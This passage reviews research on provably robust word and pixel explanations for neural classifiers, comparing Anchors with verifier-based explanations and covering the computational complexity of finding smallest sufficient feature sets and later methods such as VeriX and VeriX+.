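Lopardo and colleagues illustrate Anchors with a restaurant review that praises the menu and the food and calls the service "not bad" and the prices "fine". A classifier labels the review positive, and Anchors returns {great, not, bad, fine} with a precision of 0.97. Such a set of words is called an *anchor*.

A precision of 0.97 means that 97 per cent of the random variants that keep these four words get the same label as the original. Ribeiro and colleagues required at least 0.95. Nobody can compute the exact precision for an arbitrary classifier, so the program estimates it from samples and accepts an anchor only if its precision reaches the threshold at a chosen confidence level.

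The search starts with an empty set and tries adding each word. To save time, the program repeatedly samples the candidate with the best results so far and the rival that could still turn out to be better, until it can tell closely enough which is better. It keeps the ten best candidates, tries adding another word to each, and repeats the process. Of the sets that meet the threshold, it returns the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of variants the set applies to. Ribeiro and colleagues report that each explanation took from a few seconds to a few minutes. The program only needs to run the classifier, so it also works on networks far too large for a verifier.

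The precision depends on how the program makes the variants. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues described replacing words with similar words of the same part of speech. But Lopardo and colleagues found that the released code, by default, gives each word outside the anchor a 50% chance of being replaced with the placeholder "UNK". Users can choose to have the language model BERT suggest real words instead. La Malfa and colleagues also used replacements from a language model.

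### High precision, few guarantees

La Malfa and colleagues computed anchors for four combinations of network and dataset, then used a verifier to check whether each anchor was a robust explanation. They let the words outside the anchor vary within boxes around those words' $k$ nearest neighbours.

| Network | Dataset | $k$ | Average precision | Provably robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SST | 15 | 0.996 | 12.5% |
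| Fully connected | Twitter | 15 | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | SST | 25 | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 25 | 0.971 | 5.4% |

Almost none of the anchors had the guarantee, despite their high precision. La Malfa and colleagues argued that an anchor that holds up under a language model's changes should usually hold up inside the boxes too, because the boxes are small compared with the range of replacements the language model can suggest.

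One problem with this argument is that the boxes aren't part of that range, because a language model suggests words and most points in a box don't correspond to any word. The 2021 verifier had to cover the entire box around each word's neighbours, so an anchor can fail because of a combination of vectors that no sampler could produce. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) inaccurately describes the 2021 method as replacing each word with one of a finite set of neighbours, which would make the two tests more alike.

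The more basic problem is that precision is an average, while robustness depends on the worst case. Suppose an anchor leaves 20 words free, and replacing each can raise or lower the margin by up to 0.3. If the effects add and the margin is 4.5, the worst combination lowers it by 6 and flips the label, so the anchor isn't robust. But if each random replacement is equally likely to have any effect between −0.3 and 0.3, the total drop will exceed 4.5 only about once in 27 billion samples, so the anchor's precision will still be practically 1.

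The released code makes extreme combinations even rarer because it leaves each word outside the anchor unchanged half the time. With 20 such words, it replaces all of them in only about one sample in a million, whereas every verifier query allows all 20 to change at once.

The low percentages are therefore not evidence that Anchors misestimates its precision. La Malfa and colleagues note that Anchors was not designed to give this kind of guarantee. But the results do show that high precision is a very poor substitute for a proof, since treating these anchors as guarantees over the boxes would have been wrong at least seven times out of eight.

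The differences between the rows mean less. La Malfa and colleagues describe anchors as even more brittle for convolutional networks, but they also used larger boxes for them, and a larger box can only make an explanation less robust. They don't state how many anchors each percentage is based on, but the samples were probably small, since 12.5 and 7.5 per cent would be five and three out of 40, and 5.4 per cent would be two out of 37.

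### Repaired anchors

La Malfa and colleagues also used include constraints to repair anchors. They gave three examples, all SST reviews that a convolutional network classified correctly. One was the sentence about the film that was "not nearly as dreadful as expected".

This shows that repair can work on texts of this length. Its usefulness depends on how many words it adds, but La Malfa and colleagues don't report an average.

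The guarantee also applies only inside the boxes. A language model may suggest a replacement outside them, and the proof doesn't rule out that it flips the label. Someone who cares about both kinds of change would also have to estimate the precision of the repaired anchor.

### Do the explanations help people?

La Malfa and colleagues call their explanations compact and meaningful, but they didn't test them on readers. They also didn't measure whether the explanations help anyone find errors faster, predict what a classifier will do, or decide when to distrust it.

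The closest evidence comes from the 2018 study of Anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course to predict a model's answers on new cases. Two models used tables of personal data to predict income or re-arrest. A third answered written questions about two pictures. The students could reply "I don't know", and accuracy covers only their other answers. This table shows the results, in per cent, with no explanation and after one LIME explanation or anchor.

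| Task | Correct: none | Correct: LIME | Correct: anchor | Answered: none | Answered: LIME | Answered: anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
| Re-arrest | 83.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 63.5 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| First picture | 61.5 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 39.8 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| Second picture | 68.4 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 30.8 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

With an anchor, students answered fewer questions but were nearly always right when they did. They were also faster, taking 13 seconds per income prediction compared with 28.5 with LIME. But after two explanations on the income task, students with LIME were more accurate, at 89.9 per cent compared with 87.4 per cent for those with anchors, although they took more than three times as long.

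These results suggest that people find a short list of sufficient conditions easy to use. But the students were using anchors as rules for new cases, and a robust explanation doesn't support that use, even though it comes with a proof. If {brilliant} is a robust explanation for one review, the proof covers only versions of that review with small changes to the other words, not a different review that also contains "brilliant". A reader who sees the word "guaranteed" might well overlook that limit and trust the explanation too much.

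Length is another concern. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) cites 1956 work by the psychologist George Miller to argue that more than nine features are probably too many for a person to process. This limit comes from general psychology rather than from tests of explanations. If it is right, the seven-word explanation of the "Derrida" fragment is short enough, but the ten-word one for the "lord of the rings" review is too long.

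The case for formal explanations rests mostly on the harm that unreliable ones could do. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, argues that explanations without rigorous guarantees can mislead decision-makers, especially where safety is at stake. The Anchors comparison shows how that could happen, but it doesn't show that people make better decisions when they have a proof. A limited search found no user studies of formal explanations, though some may exist, so any benefit to readers remains a conjecture.

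Some uses of formal explanations don't depend on whether a reader understands them. Wu and colleagues use them to detect misclassified inputs and inputs unlike the training data. Success is much easier to measure in these tasks, because one can count the errors the method catches.

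## How hard the guarantee is

The 2021 runs took from under a second to more than two hours. A better algorithm might remove the delays, or there might be no algorithm that is always fast. Complexity theorists study this question by looking at how the work must grow with the size of the input. They consider an algorithm fast if its running time is *polynomial*, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube.

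### Short proofs of "yes" and "no"

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions. The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. "Can the prediction change when these words are free to vary?" is in NP because a counterexample proves a "yes", and checking it takes one run of the network.

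Asking whether a set of words is robust is the opposite of asking whether a counterexample exists, so a counterexample proves that the answer is "no". The question is therefore in coNP, the class of questions where every "no" has a short proof. A "yes" may have no short proof, because the obvious proof would have to cover every permitted combination.

To turn the search for a smallest explanation into a yes-or-no question, one sets a limit $k$ and asks whether any robust explanation has at most $k$ words:

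$$\exists E \subseteq F,\; |E| \le k,\;\; \forall x' \in \mathcal{B}_E(t): \; M(x') = M(x)$$

Neither answer has an obvious short proof. Proving "yes" requires naming the set $E$ and ruling out every change to the other words that would break the guarantee, while proving "no" requires a counterexample for every candidate set. Questions of this form, about whether some choice works against every response, make up the class $\Sigma_2^p$, the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*. It contains exactly the questions that would be in NP if the proof checker could consult a perfect verifier in a single step.

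A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. It is *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP and that NP is smaller than $\Sigma_2^p$, but nobody has proved either. The hardness results below all rest on beliefs of this kind.

### One query per word

An irreducible explanation is much easier to find than a smallest one. The method from the four-word review frees one word at a time and fixes it again if the query fails. It needs to test each word only once, because fixing more words never breaks robustness.

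Suppose the method tests "moving" while a set $S$ of words is fixed, and $S$ without "moving" isn't robust. The method may free more words later, so the final explanation $E$ is a subset of $S$. If $E$ without "moving" were robust, $S$ without "moving" would be too, because fixing more words can't break robustness. That contradicts the test result, so "moving" is still needed in $E$.

A text of 100 words therefore takes 100 queries, although it has $2^{100}$ subsets, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

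For every text, there is also an order in which this method finds a smallest explanation, which is to test the words outside that explanation first. The method can free all of those words and then has to keep every remaining one. The extra difficulty of finding a smallest explanation comes from not knowing this order, and a bad order can produce a much larger explanation. Suppose 100 features are all true and the classifier computes "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃ and … and x₁₀₀)". The smallest explanation is {x₁}, but a method that tests x₁ first frees it and returns the other 99.

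Listing all the irreducible explanations and picking the smallest can also be impractical, because there can be too many. No irreducible explanation contains another, so a ten-word text can have at most 252 of them, which is the number of ways to choose five words from ten. A text reaches this maximum if, for example, the margin is 5.5 and each word can lower it by 1. Any five words can then be free but no six can, so every set of five fixed words is an irreducible explanation. The maximum is 5,200,300 for 25 words and about $10^{29}$ for 100.

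### Linear models, trees and networks

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard these questions are for three types of classifier with yes-or-no features and two classes. A freed feature may take either value.

| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
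| Is there a sufficient set of at most $k$ features? | P | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Can changing at most $k$ features flip the prediction? | P | P | NP-complete |

A *perceptron* is a linear classifier. It adds up a constant and the weights of the features that are present, and predicts "positive" if the total is at least zero. Suppose the constant is 3 and the weights are 3 for "moving", −5 for "dull" and −2 for "long". A review that contains "moving" and "long" but not "dull" scores 3 + 3 − 2 = 4.

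Freeing "moving" can lower the score by 3 points, because the word may disappear, and freeing "dull" can lower it by 5, because the word may appear. Freeing "long" can't lower the score, since removing the word would only raise it. As with neural additive models, the algorithm sorts the features by these losses and fixes those with the largest losses first. Here it fixes only "dull", which leaves a possible loss of 3, so the smallest explanation of this positive review is the absence of "dull". Sorting works because swapping a fixed feature for one with a larger loss never increases the total loss the freed features can cause.

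Checking a set is also easy for a decision tree: delete the branches that contradict the fixed features and see whether all the leaves still reachable have the same label. Barceló and colleagues showed that finding a smallest set is hard by translating a known NP-complete problem into it. That problem is to pick at most $k$ points in a graph whose arrows never form a loop, so that every other point has an arrow from a picked one. They built a tree with one feature per point and explained the input where every feature is 1. If the tree reaches a feature that is 0, it checks whether any point with an arrow to that feature's point has a 1, and outputs "no" if none does. A set of features is sufficient exactly when the corresponding points solve the graph problem.

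Multilayer networks are harder because they can imitate any logical formula. A ReLU unit computes "not $x$" as $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ and "$x$ and $y$" as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$. The formula "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" becomes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 - 1)\big)$$

Checking an explanation is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula is true for all values of its variables, which is coNP-complete. To decide this for a formula, one can build its network, pick any input, and check that the network outputs 1 and that the empty set is a sufficient explanation.

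For the smallest explanation, Barceló and colleagues started from *Shortest Implicant Core*, which Umans had shown to be $\Sigma_2^p$-complete in 2001. Given a formula made of terms joined by "or", the task is to decide whether some $k$ conditions from the last term are enough to make the whole formula true. In "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)", the last term is "x₂ and x₃". Neither condition is enough alone, so the answer for $k = 1$ is no. But an explanation of the input where all three variables are true could use x₁ alone, which isn't in the last term, so the answer would wrongly become yes.

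Barceló and colleagues prevent this by making $k+1$ copies of every variable outside the last term and requiring the formula to hold for each copy. The example becomes "(a or (x₂ and x₃)) and (b or (x₂ and x₃))". Fixing a alone no longer works, because b and x₂ could both be false. An explanation can fix only $k$ features, so it always leaves at least one copy untouched, and the outside variables can't help.

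The last row of the table covers finding counterexamples that change as few features as possible, which the 2021 attack routine searched for at random. Even this problem is NP-complete for networks.

### From yes-or-no features to word boxes

None of these theorems involves embeddings. In the 2021 method, a freed word can take any vector in a box, but a small change to the construction shows that the extra points don't make the problem easier.

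If each input can take any value from 0 to 1, we can add a term $C \cdot \min(x, 1-x)$ to the network's margin for each input $x$. ReLU units can compute this term because $\min(x, 1-x) = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ on that range. The term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. If $C$ is larger than the steepest slope of the original margin, moving an input to the nearer end of its range never raises the new margin. So if any point in the box flips the label, some corner does too, and the corners are exactly the yes-or-no inputs of the original theorem.

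If a vocabulary has two words whose embeddings are the numbers 0 and 1, the box around both words is the range from 0 to 1. Both hardness results for networks therefore hold for the nearest-neighbour boxes of 2021. They also hold for ε-balls with ε = 1 if the network first clips each number to that range.

Using boxes doesn't push the problem for ReLU networks beyond these classes either. Once we fix which ReLU units are on, the remaining conditions on a counterexample are linear, and linear conditions that have a solution always have one that is short to write down. Refaeli and colleagues cite Sälzer and Lange (2021) for the result that verification is NP-complete even for very simple ReLU networks.

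The positive result for perceptrons also carries over. If a two-class classifier is linear in the embeddings, the worst drop for a word is a sum over its coordinates, and the drops of different words add. If all words have the same cost, sorting them by their drops then finds a smallest explanation. With unequal costs, choosing which words to free becomes the *knapsack problem* of packing the most valuable load under a weight limit. This problem is NP-hard in general, but a standard method solves it quickly when the costs are small whole numbers.

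### Nearly the smallest

In general, finding an explanation that is at most a few times longer than the smallest one is no easier. To see why, we can take any formula $F$, make 1,000 copies of it with separate variables, and build a network for "x₀ and copy 1 and copy 2 and … and copy 1,000". We then explain an input where everything is true.

If $F$ is true for all values, {x₀} is a complete explanation. If $F$ is false for some values, an explanation has to fix at least one variable in every copy, because a copy with no fixed variables could become false. The smallest explanation therefore has either one feature or at least 1,001. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of 1,000 of the smallest size, because such an algorithm could tell these two cases apart and so decide whether any formula is always true.

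*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) proves a limit for explanations that hold with a given probability. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an explanation within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest size for every classifier with $d$ yes-or-no features, for any $\alpha$ above zero. Returning the whole input is always within a factor of $d$, so no such algorithm can guarantee much better than this useless answer. With 100 features and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the factor $d^{1-\alpha}$ is about 63.

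Approximation is also a problem for decision trees, as the title of *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) indicates. A short explanation may be hard to find even when explanations are easy to check.

### Most changes instead of all

Wäldchen and colleagues were mainly interested in a weaker guarantee. They call a set of features *δ-relevant* if the prediction stays the same with probability at least $\delta$ when those features are fixed and each of the others is set by a fair coin flip. At $\delta = 1$ this is an ordinary sufficient explanation.

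Lowering $\delta$ from 1 to 0.95 makes the exact problem harder. One counterexample refutes a claim about all changes, but with 20 freed yes-or-no features, refuting a claim about 95 per cent of the changes takes 52,429. Checking one set therefore requires counting, a task in the class PP, which contains questions about whether most possible combinations have some property. For $0.5 \le \delta < 1$, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most $k$ features exists is complete for NP^PP. This class covers searches in which every check is a counting problem, and it contains all of $\Sigma_2^p$.

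However, the counting is only hard when the true probability is very close to $\delta$. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also studied a version that only has to distinguish sets with a probability of at least $\delta$ from sets with at most $\delta - \gamma$, which sampling can do. If $\gamma$ is 0.05, 879 random inputs give the right answer at least two times out of three, and about 5,500 reduce the risk of error to one in a thousand, regardless of the number of features. Anchors uses a similar method.

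Sampling works for any random changes that a program can generate, including changes to words, whereas the completeness theorem covers only independent coin flips on yes-or-no features. But sampling only makes each check easier, and the search through sets remains. The limit on approximation applies even with the gap $\gamma$. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen et al., 2021), the journal version of the work, states the same result.

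The probabilistic version also loses the property that made irreducible explanations easy, because fixing another variable can lower the probability. Wäldchen and colleagues use the formula "(x₁ and x₂) or not x₃" as an illustration. Suppose the input to be explained has all three variables true. With nothing fixed, the formula is true for 62.5 per cent of inputs. Fixing x₃ as true lowers that to 25 per cent.

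Suppose the required probability is 60 per cent. A method that starts with all three features fixed and tests them in order can't free x₁ or x₂, because freeing either one would lower the probability to 50 per cent. It can free x₃, so it returns {x₁, x₂}. But once x₃ is free, x₁ could be freed too, and even the empty set meets the requirement. One pass no longer guarantees an irreducible explanation, even if every probability is exact.

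### Explanations for every input

Some related problems are easier. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied *global* sufficient sets, which determine the prediction for every input rather than for one. They also worked with yes-or-no features, but state that many of their results carry over to real-valued ones.

A classifier can have exponentially many irreducible explanations for one input, but it has only one irreducible global set, which consists of every feature that can flip the prediction for some input when changed alone. Every global set must contain these features. It can omit the rest, because changing them one after another never changes the prediction.

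For a neural network, finding the smallest global set is therefore easier than explaining one decision. It takes one NP question per feature, which is whether two inputs that differ only in that feature can get different predictions. For decision trees, the global problem is in P. For linear models, the global problem is harder than explaining one decision, and it is coNP-complete. A feature with a small weight matters only if some combination of the other weights brings the total very close to the boundary. Finding such a combination is a version of the subset-sum problem, an NP-complete problem about picking numbers that add up to a target.

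Global sets are of little use for text classifiers of the 2021 type. These classifiers use positions in the text as features, and almost any position will matter in some text, so the global set will usually be the entire input.

### Ensembles

An *ensemble* combines the votes of several models. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) found that ensembles of decision trees or linear models are as hard to explain as neural networks. Checking whether a set is sufficient is coNP-complete, and finding a smallest sufficient set is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. The proofs use yes-or-no features, but Bassan and colleagues say the findings extend to real-valued ones.

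The tasks remain intractable even when the individual models are very small. Using fewer models helps with trees but not with linear models, where two are enough to make the tasks intractable. Two linear models can encode subset-sum with the conditions that a sum is at least a target and at most the same target, which both hold only when the sum equals the target. With three trees of 100 leaves each, a program can check a set by going through at most a million combinations of one leaf per tree. Finding a smallest explanation is still NP-hard, as it is even for a single tree.

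### Additive networks with interactions

Neural additive models have one small network per feature. The number of verifier queries needed to find a smallest explanation for them grows only in proportion to the size of the model, though each query can still be hard. Refaeli and colleagues concluded that the problem becomes $\Sigma_2^p$-hard again if some of the small networks can take in a few features at once, even with a fixed limit on how many features interact in each network.

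The paper's proof seems to have a gap. It starts from formulas in which no term has more than $d$ variables, for some constant $d$, but also requires one of those terms to contain every variable. Such a formula has at most $d$ variables, so a program can solve it quickly by trying every assignment. The theorem is still true, and a different construction proves it with interactions of only three features.

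The reduction starts from a statement of the form "there are values of u₁, …, uₙ such that, for all values of v₁, …, vₘ, at least one of the given terms is true", where each term has at most three conditions. Deciding whether such statements are true is a standard $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem. The additive model has one feature for each v and two for each u, one for "u is true" and one for "u is false". In the input to be explained, both features of every pair are 1, and the v values make at least one term true.

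The score starts at −½, gains 1 for every true term, and takes a large penalty for every pair in which both features are 0. No part of the score depends on more than three features. To be sufficient, an explanation with at most $n$ features has to fix at least one feature in each pair, since otherwise the penalty could make the score negative. There are $n$ pairs, so it fixes exactly one feature in each and leaves every v free. This amounts to choosing a value for each u, and the explanation is sufficient exactly when those values make the statement true.

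This proof, like that of Refaeli and colleagues, uses yes-or-no features. For continuous inputs, Refaeli and colleagues refer to the method of Sälzer and Lange. The extra term from the section on boxes also works here, because it handles one input at a time and so keeps the model additive.

Refaeli and colleagues also identify a manageable case, in which merging all components that share a feature produces no large groups. They can then treat each group as a single component and again need only a linear number of solver calls. This would suit a text model in which words interact in separate pairs, but not one in which every word interacts with the next, because each pair would share a word with the following pair and merging them would put the whole text in one group.

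For other models, they use the stricter test from the example in which two components assumed different values for the same freed feature. This test also needs only a linear number of solver calls. Any explanation that passes is valid, but a shorter valid explanation may fail.

### What worst-case hardness predicts

The hardness theorem concerns the worst case as networks grow, and its proof uses networks built to imitate logical formulas. Training on film reviews may never produce such networks, although no theorem rules it out. So we can't infer the running time for a particular classifier and text from the class $\Sigma_2^p$.

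The number of ReLU units that can switch on or off within the boxes is a better guide to the difficulty. If none can switch, the network is linear throughout the region, and for two classes and equal costs the perceptron method finds a smallest explanation by sorting. If only a few can switch, a verifier has few cases to check. Larger boxes usually leave more units undecided, which helps explain why the 2021 algorithms slowed down so much as ε grew.

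The difficulty also depends on the length of the smallest explanation. To find out whether a 100-word text has a robust explanation of at most three words, we only need to check the 161,700 sets of exactly three, because a robust explanation stays robust when words are added to it. For five words, there are about 75 million sets. For any fixed explanation length, the number of sets is polynomial in the length of the text, but the exponent grows with the explanation length.

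*Parameterized complexity* studies effects like this by measuring how the work depends on one quantity, such as explanation length, separately from the size of the input. Barceló and colleagues call their focus on the worst case a limitation and recommend looking for such quantities. They began with network depth. Ordinary complexity classes can't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because all the hardness results already hold for networks with a few layers. Using the finer parameterized classes, and under further unproven assumptions, they showed that finding the smallest change that flips a prediction is strictly easier for six-layer networks than for 36-layer ones, as long as the weights have few digits. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to a range of other models.

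An explanation that is easy to compute can still be hard to understand, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. A program can quickly find the smallest explanation of a perceptron with 10,000 features, but if that explanation has 4,000 features, nobody will learn much from it.

A single robustness query can be written as one mixed integer program of reasonable size. The search for a smallest explanation can't, unless NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ are the same, so a general method has to call its solver repeatedly, as both 2021 algorithms do. Refaeli and colleagues point out that, under standard assumptions, even a polynomial number of verifier queries isn't enough in the worst case. Faster verifiers shorten each query but don't reduce the number of queries needed. A program that accepts any network will therefore sometimes run out of time unless it settles for an irreducible explanation, and even then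 a single query may be too hard to finish.

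## Since 2022: weaker guarantees for larger networks

To run faster, most later methods look for an irreducible explanation rather than a minimum-cost one. Their papers usually call an irreducible explanation "optimal" or "minimal". Researchers have tested these methods mainly on images, where a *feature* is a pixel rather than a word. Fixing a pixel keeps its brightness constant, and freeing it lets the brightness vary by up to ε. Most of these methods should also work on word vectors, because a verifier treats both images and word vectors as lists of numbers, but few published tests use text.

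### One pixel at a time

In 2022, *VeriX* applied the one-pass search, which tries to free features one at a time, to image classifiers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection, has 784 pixels, so the search takes 784 queries.

In "brilliant moving funny film", testing "brilliant" last led to the shorter explanation, so the program tries to test the most influential pixels last. It changes each pixel alone, either to black or to the opposite brightness, and records how far the network's confidence falls. Then it tests the pixels in order from the smallest fall to the largest.

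This table compares that order with a random one on MNIST and the GTSRB traffic signs. The verifier was either complete, with a limit of 300 seconds per query, or incomplete, relying on linear relaxation.

| Images | Order | Complete: pixels | Complete: seconds | Incomplete: pixels | Incomplete: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | by influence | 180.6 | 175 | 330.8 | 106 |
| MNIST | random | 294.2 | 157 | 467.4 | 100 |
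| GTSRB | by influence | 357.0 | 854 | 385.2 | 858 |
| GTSRB | random | 383.5 | 814 | 400.2 | 816 |

With the complete verifier, a random order made the MNIST explanations 63 per cent longer. Explanations from both orders are "optimal" by the paper's definition, so the term does not show how close an explanation is to the smallest.

The incomplete verifier made the MNIST explanations 83 per cent longer, because the program has to fix a pixel whenever the verifier's result is inconclusive. On GTSRB, it made little difference to length and saved no time. The permitted changes to GTSRB images were a tenth as large, and the linear bounds were often tight enough by themselves over such small regions.

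An incomplete verifier can handle much larger networks, though. Using one, VeriX took 31 minutes to explain each decision of an MNIST network with about 51,000 ReLUs, and nearly two and a half hours for each decision of a GTSRB network with about 106,000. These explanations are robust, but nobody knows how many of their pixels are necessary.

As under the 2021 guarantee, the explanations are always robust. They are also irreducible if the verifier settles every query, but they are no longer guaranteed to have the lowest total weight. The definition also drops the weights, so every pixel counts equally.

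Applying this method to text should need only minor changes. The program would free all the coordinates of a word together and let them range over the word's perturbation set. The nearest-neighbour boxes of 2021 are continuous regions, not finite sets of words as *VeriX* describes them, so the same kind of verifier can handle them. For protected words, the program would first free them all in one query, then continue from there if the verifier proves that the prediction holds. A 25-word text takes 25 queries per order, so a user could try several orders and keep the shortest explanation.

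One pass can also help find a smallest explanation. When a complete verifier determines that a feature must stay fixed, it also returns a counterexample for that feature, which *VeriX* presents to the user as an extra result. When the search on the film review returns {moving, funny}, it has found one counterexample that changes "brilliant" and "moving" and another that changes "brilliant" and "funny". The smallest set that includes a word from each is {brilliant}. Given these two counterexamples at the start, the hitting-set algorithm of 2021 would propose {brilliant} first and need only one query to prove it.

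### Better orders and larger steps

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) improved the order of the queries and reduced their number. Its program, VeriX+, frees each feature on its own and computes a lower bound on the score of the predicted class. It tests the features with the highest bounds first, since freeing them seems to lower the score least. This ranking takes the size of the permitted changes into account, unlike the earlier one.

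In the film review, the margin is at least 4.3 when only "film" is freed, 2.5 when only "moving" or only "funny" is freed, and 1.5 when only "brilliant" is freed. The search therefore tests "brilliant" last and finds the smallest explanation. Testing words in this order always works when their effects on the margin add up and their costs are equal, but it can fail when words interact. Suppose a text has a margin of 4.5, and freeing "not" alone lowers it by only 1. Freeing three other words can lower it by 1.2 each, or 3.6 together, but freeing "not" along with any of them flips the label. The search frees "not" first and then has to fix the other three words, although fixing "not" alone would have been enough.

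VeriX+ can also test many features in one query. Its *binary search* splits the list in half and tries to free the first half. If that succeeds, it tries the second half as well, and it splits any half that fails. If a text has 64 words and only the last one in the order has to stay fixed, binary search needs 12 queries instead of 64. But if every word has to stay fixed, it needs 95, because the larger queries all fail.

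The alternative is *QuickXplain*, an algorithm that Junker published in 2004 for problems with too many constraints. If the first half fails, QuickXplain tries to free the second half before it looks inside the first. This changes the order in which it frees features, and can therefore change the explanation. Here are both methods on the film review, working from left to right:

| Query | Binary search tries to free | Drop | QuickXplain tries to free | Drop |
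|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brilliant, moving | 5.0, fails | brilliant, moving | 5.0, fails |
| 2 | brilliant | 3.0, succeeds | funny, film | 2.2, succeeds |
| 3 | brilliant, moving | 5.0, fails | funny, film, brilliant | 5.2, fails |
| 4 | brilliant, funny | 5.0, fails | funny, film, moving | 4.2, succeeds |
| 5 | brilliant, film | 3.2, succeeds | all four | 7.2, fails |

Binary search returns {moving, funny}, as the one-pass search does in this order. QuickXplain happens to find {brilliant}, but it can take more queries, up to 126 for a text of 64 words.

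Wu and colleagues explained the first 100 test images in each collection, except those whose prediction stayed the same under every permitted change. The table shows average explanation sizes in pixels and average times. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs.

| Network | VeriX | New order, binary search | New order, QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 in 439 s | 100.8 in 42 s | 100.6 in 47 s |
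| GTSRB, fully connected | 529.4 in 615 s | 333.6 in 150 s | 333.4 in 196 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569.0 in 1,898 s | 355.8 in 251 s | 355.3 in 330 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 in 1,617 s | 553.5 in 371 s | 552.8 in 482 s |

Nearly all of the reduction in size comes from the new order. With the old order, QuickXplain shortened the explanations for the fully connected GTSRB network from 529 pixels to 485, but with the new order it shortened them by only a fraction of a pixel. QuickXplain seems to help mainly when the order is poor.

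The guarantee is the same as for VeriX, because these changes affect only which irreducible explanation the program finds and how quickly. A text classifier would probably gain less from them. A tweet has perhaps 25 words rather than hundreds of pixels, so there are fewer queries to save, and most of the time goes into making each query succeed. Another of the program's shortcuts, checking the most likely rival class first, does not help when the only classes are positive and negative.

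The same experiments suggest that the length of an explanation can help detect wrong predictions. For one MNIST network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. A simple classifier using length and confidence distinguished correct from wrong predictions with 82 per cent accuracy on MNIST, in a sample where half were wrong. The two measures may partly overlap, since a prediction with a small margin tends to need a long explanation. When Wu and colleagues trained the network to resist attacks, the average explanation for a correct prediction fell to 128 pixels.

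### Proofs on a smaller network

Another way to save time is to make each query easier. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* replaces the network with a smaller one whose explanations are also valid for the original. It builds the smaller network by merging neurons that behave alike over the region in question and tracking the error this introduces.

Suppose two neurons always have outputs between 0.9 and 1, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Together they contribute at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 and at most 2 × 1 − 0.9 = 1.1. The smaller network replaces both neurons with the range 0.8 to 1.1. Its outputs are therefore ranges, and each range contains the original network's output. If the bottom of the predicted class's range is above the top of every other class's range, the original network also predicts that class.

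A failure on the smaller network proves nothing, because the ranges may be too wide. If the two neurons always had equal outputs, for instance, their true contribution would be between 0.9 and 1. The program deals with this in steps:

1. Build a network with 10 per cent of the neurons and ask whether the next feature can be free.
2. If the answer is yes, free the feature.
3. If not, take the counterexample and run it through the original network. If the prediction really changes there, fix the feature.
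4. If the counterexample works only on the smaller network, restore another 10 per cent of the neurons and ask again.

The smaller networks save time. A query on GTSRB took an average of 1.9 seconds with 10 per cent of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90 per cent. The time for a whole explanation fell from 208 seconds to 122 on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 on CIFAR-10, and from 23,504 to 10,235 on GTSRB.

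In principle, this method finds the same explanation as a one-pass search in the same order. The proof assumes that the last check, on the full network, is exact. If the verifier only computes bounds there, the explanation may still contain unnecessary features. The explanation is robust either way, so a user can stop the program at any time and keep a valid explanation. After 100 seconds on MNIST, the explanations had 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the ordinary search.

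The paper also includes a small text experiment on a medical safety benchmark from the verification competition. Explanations took 0.66 seconds instead of 0.71, and averaged 6.67 features with either method. The gain was small because that network has few ReLUs to merge. The permitted changes applied to an embedding of the input, so the features were probably coordinates of that embedding rather than words, and a list of coordinates would mean nothing to a reader.

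A proper text version would have to group the coordinates by word. The program already does something similar in the image experiments, where it fixes or frees a colour pixel's three numbers together. The network would also have to be large enough for merging to help, which probably rules out the smallest networks of 2021.

### When the verifier runs out of time

All the methods so far fix a feature whenever the verifier gives no answer. On a large network this can happen for every fixed feature, and the explanation then doesn't show which features matter and which were too hard to check. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban report that earlier methods had produced irreducible explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. On networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, the standard method produced large robust sets without finding any counterexamples.

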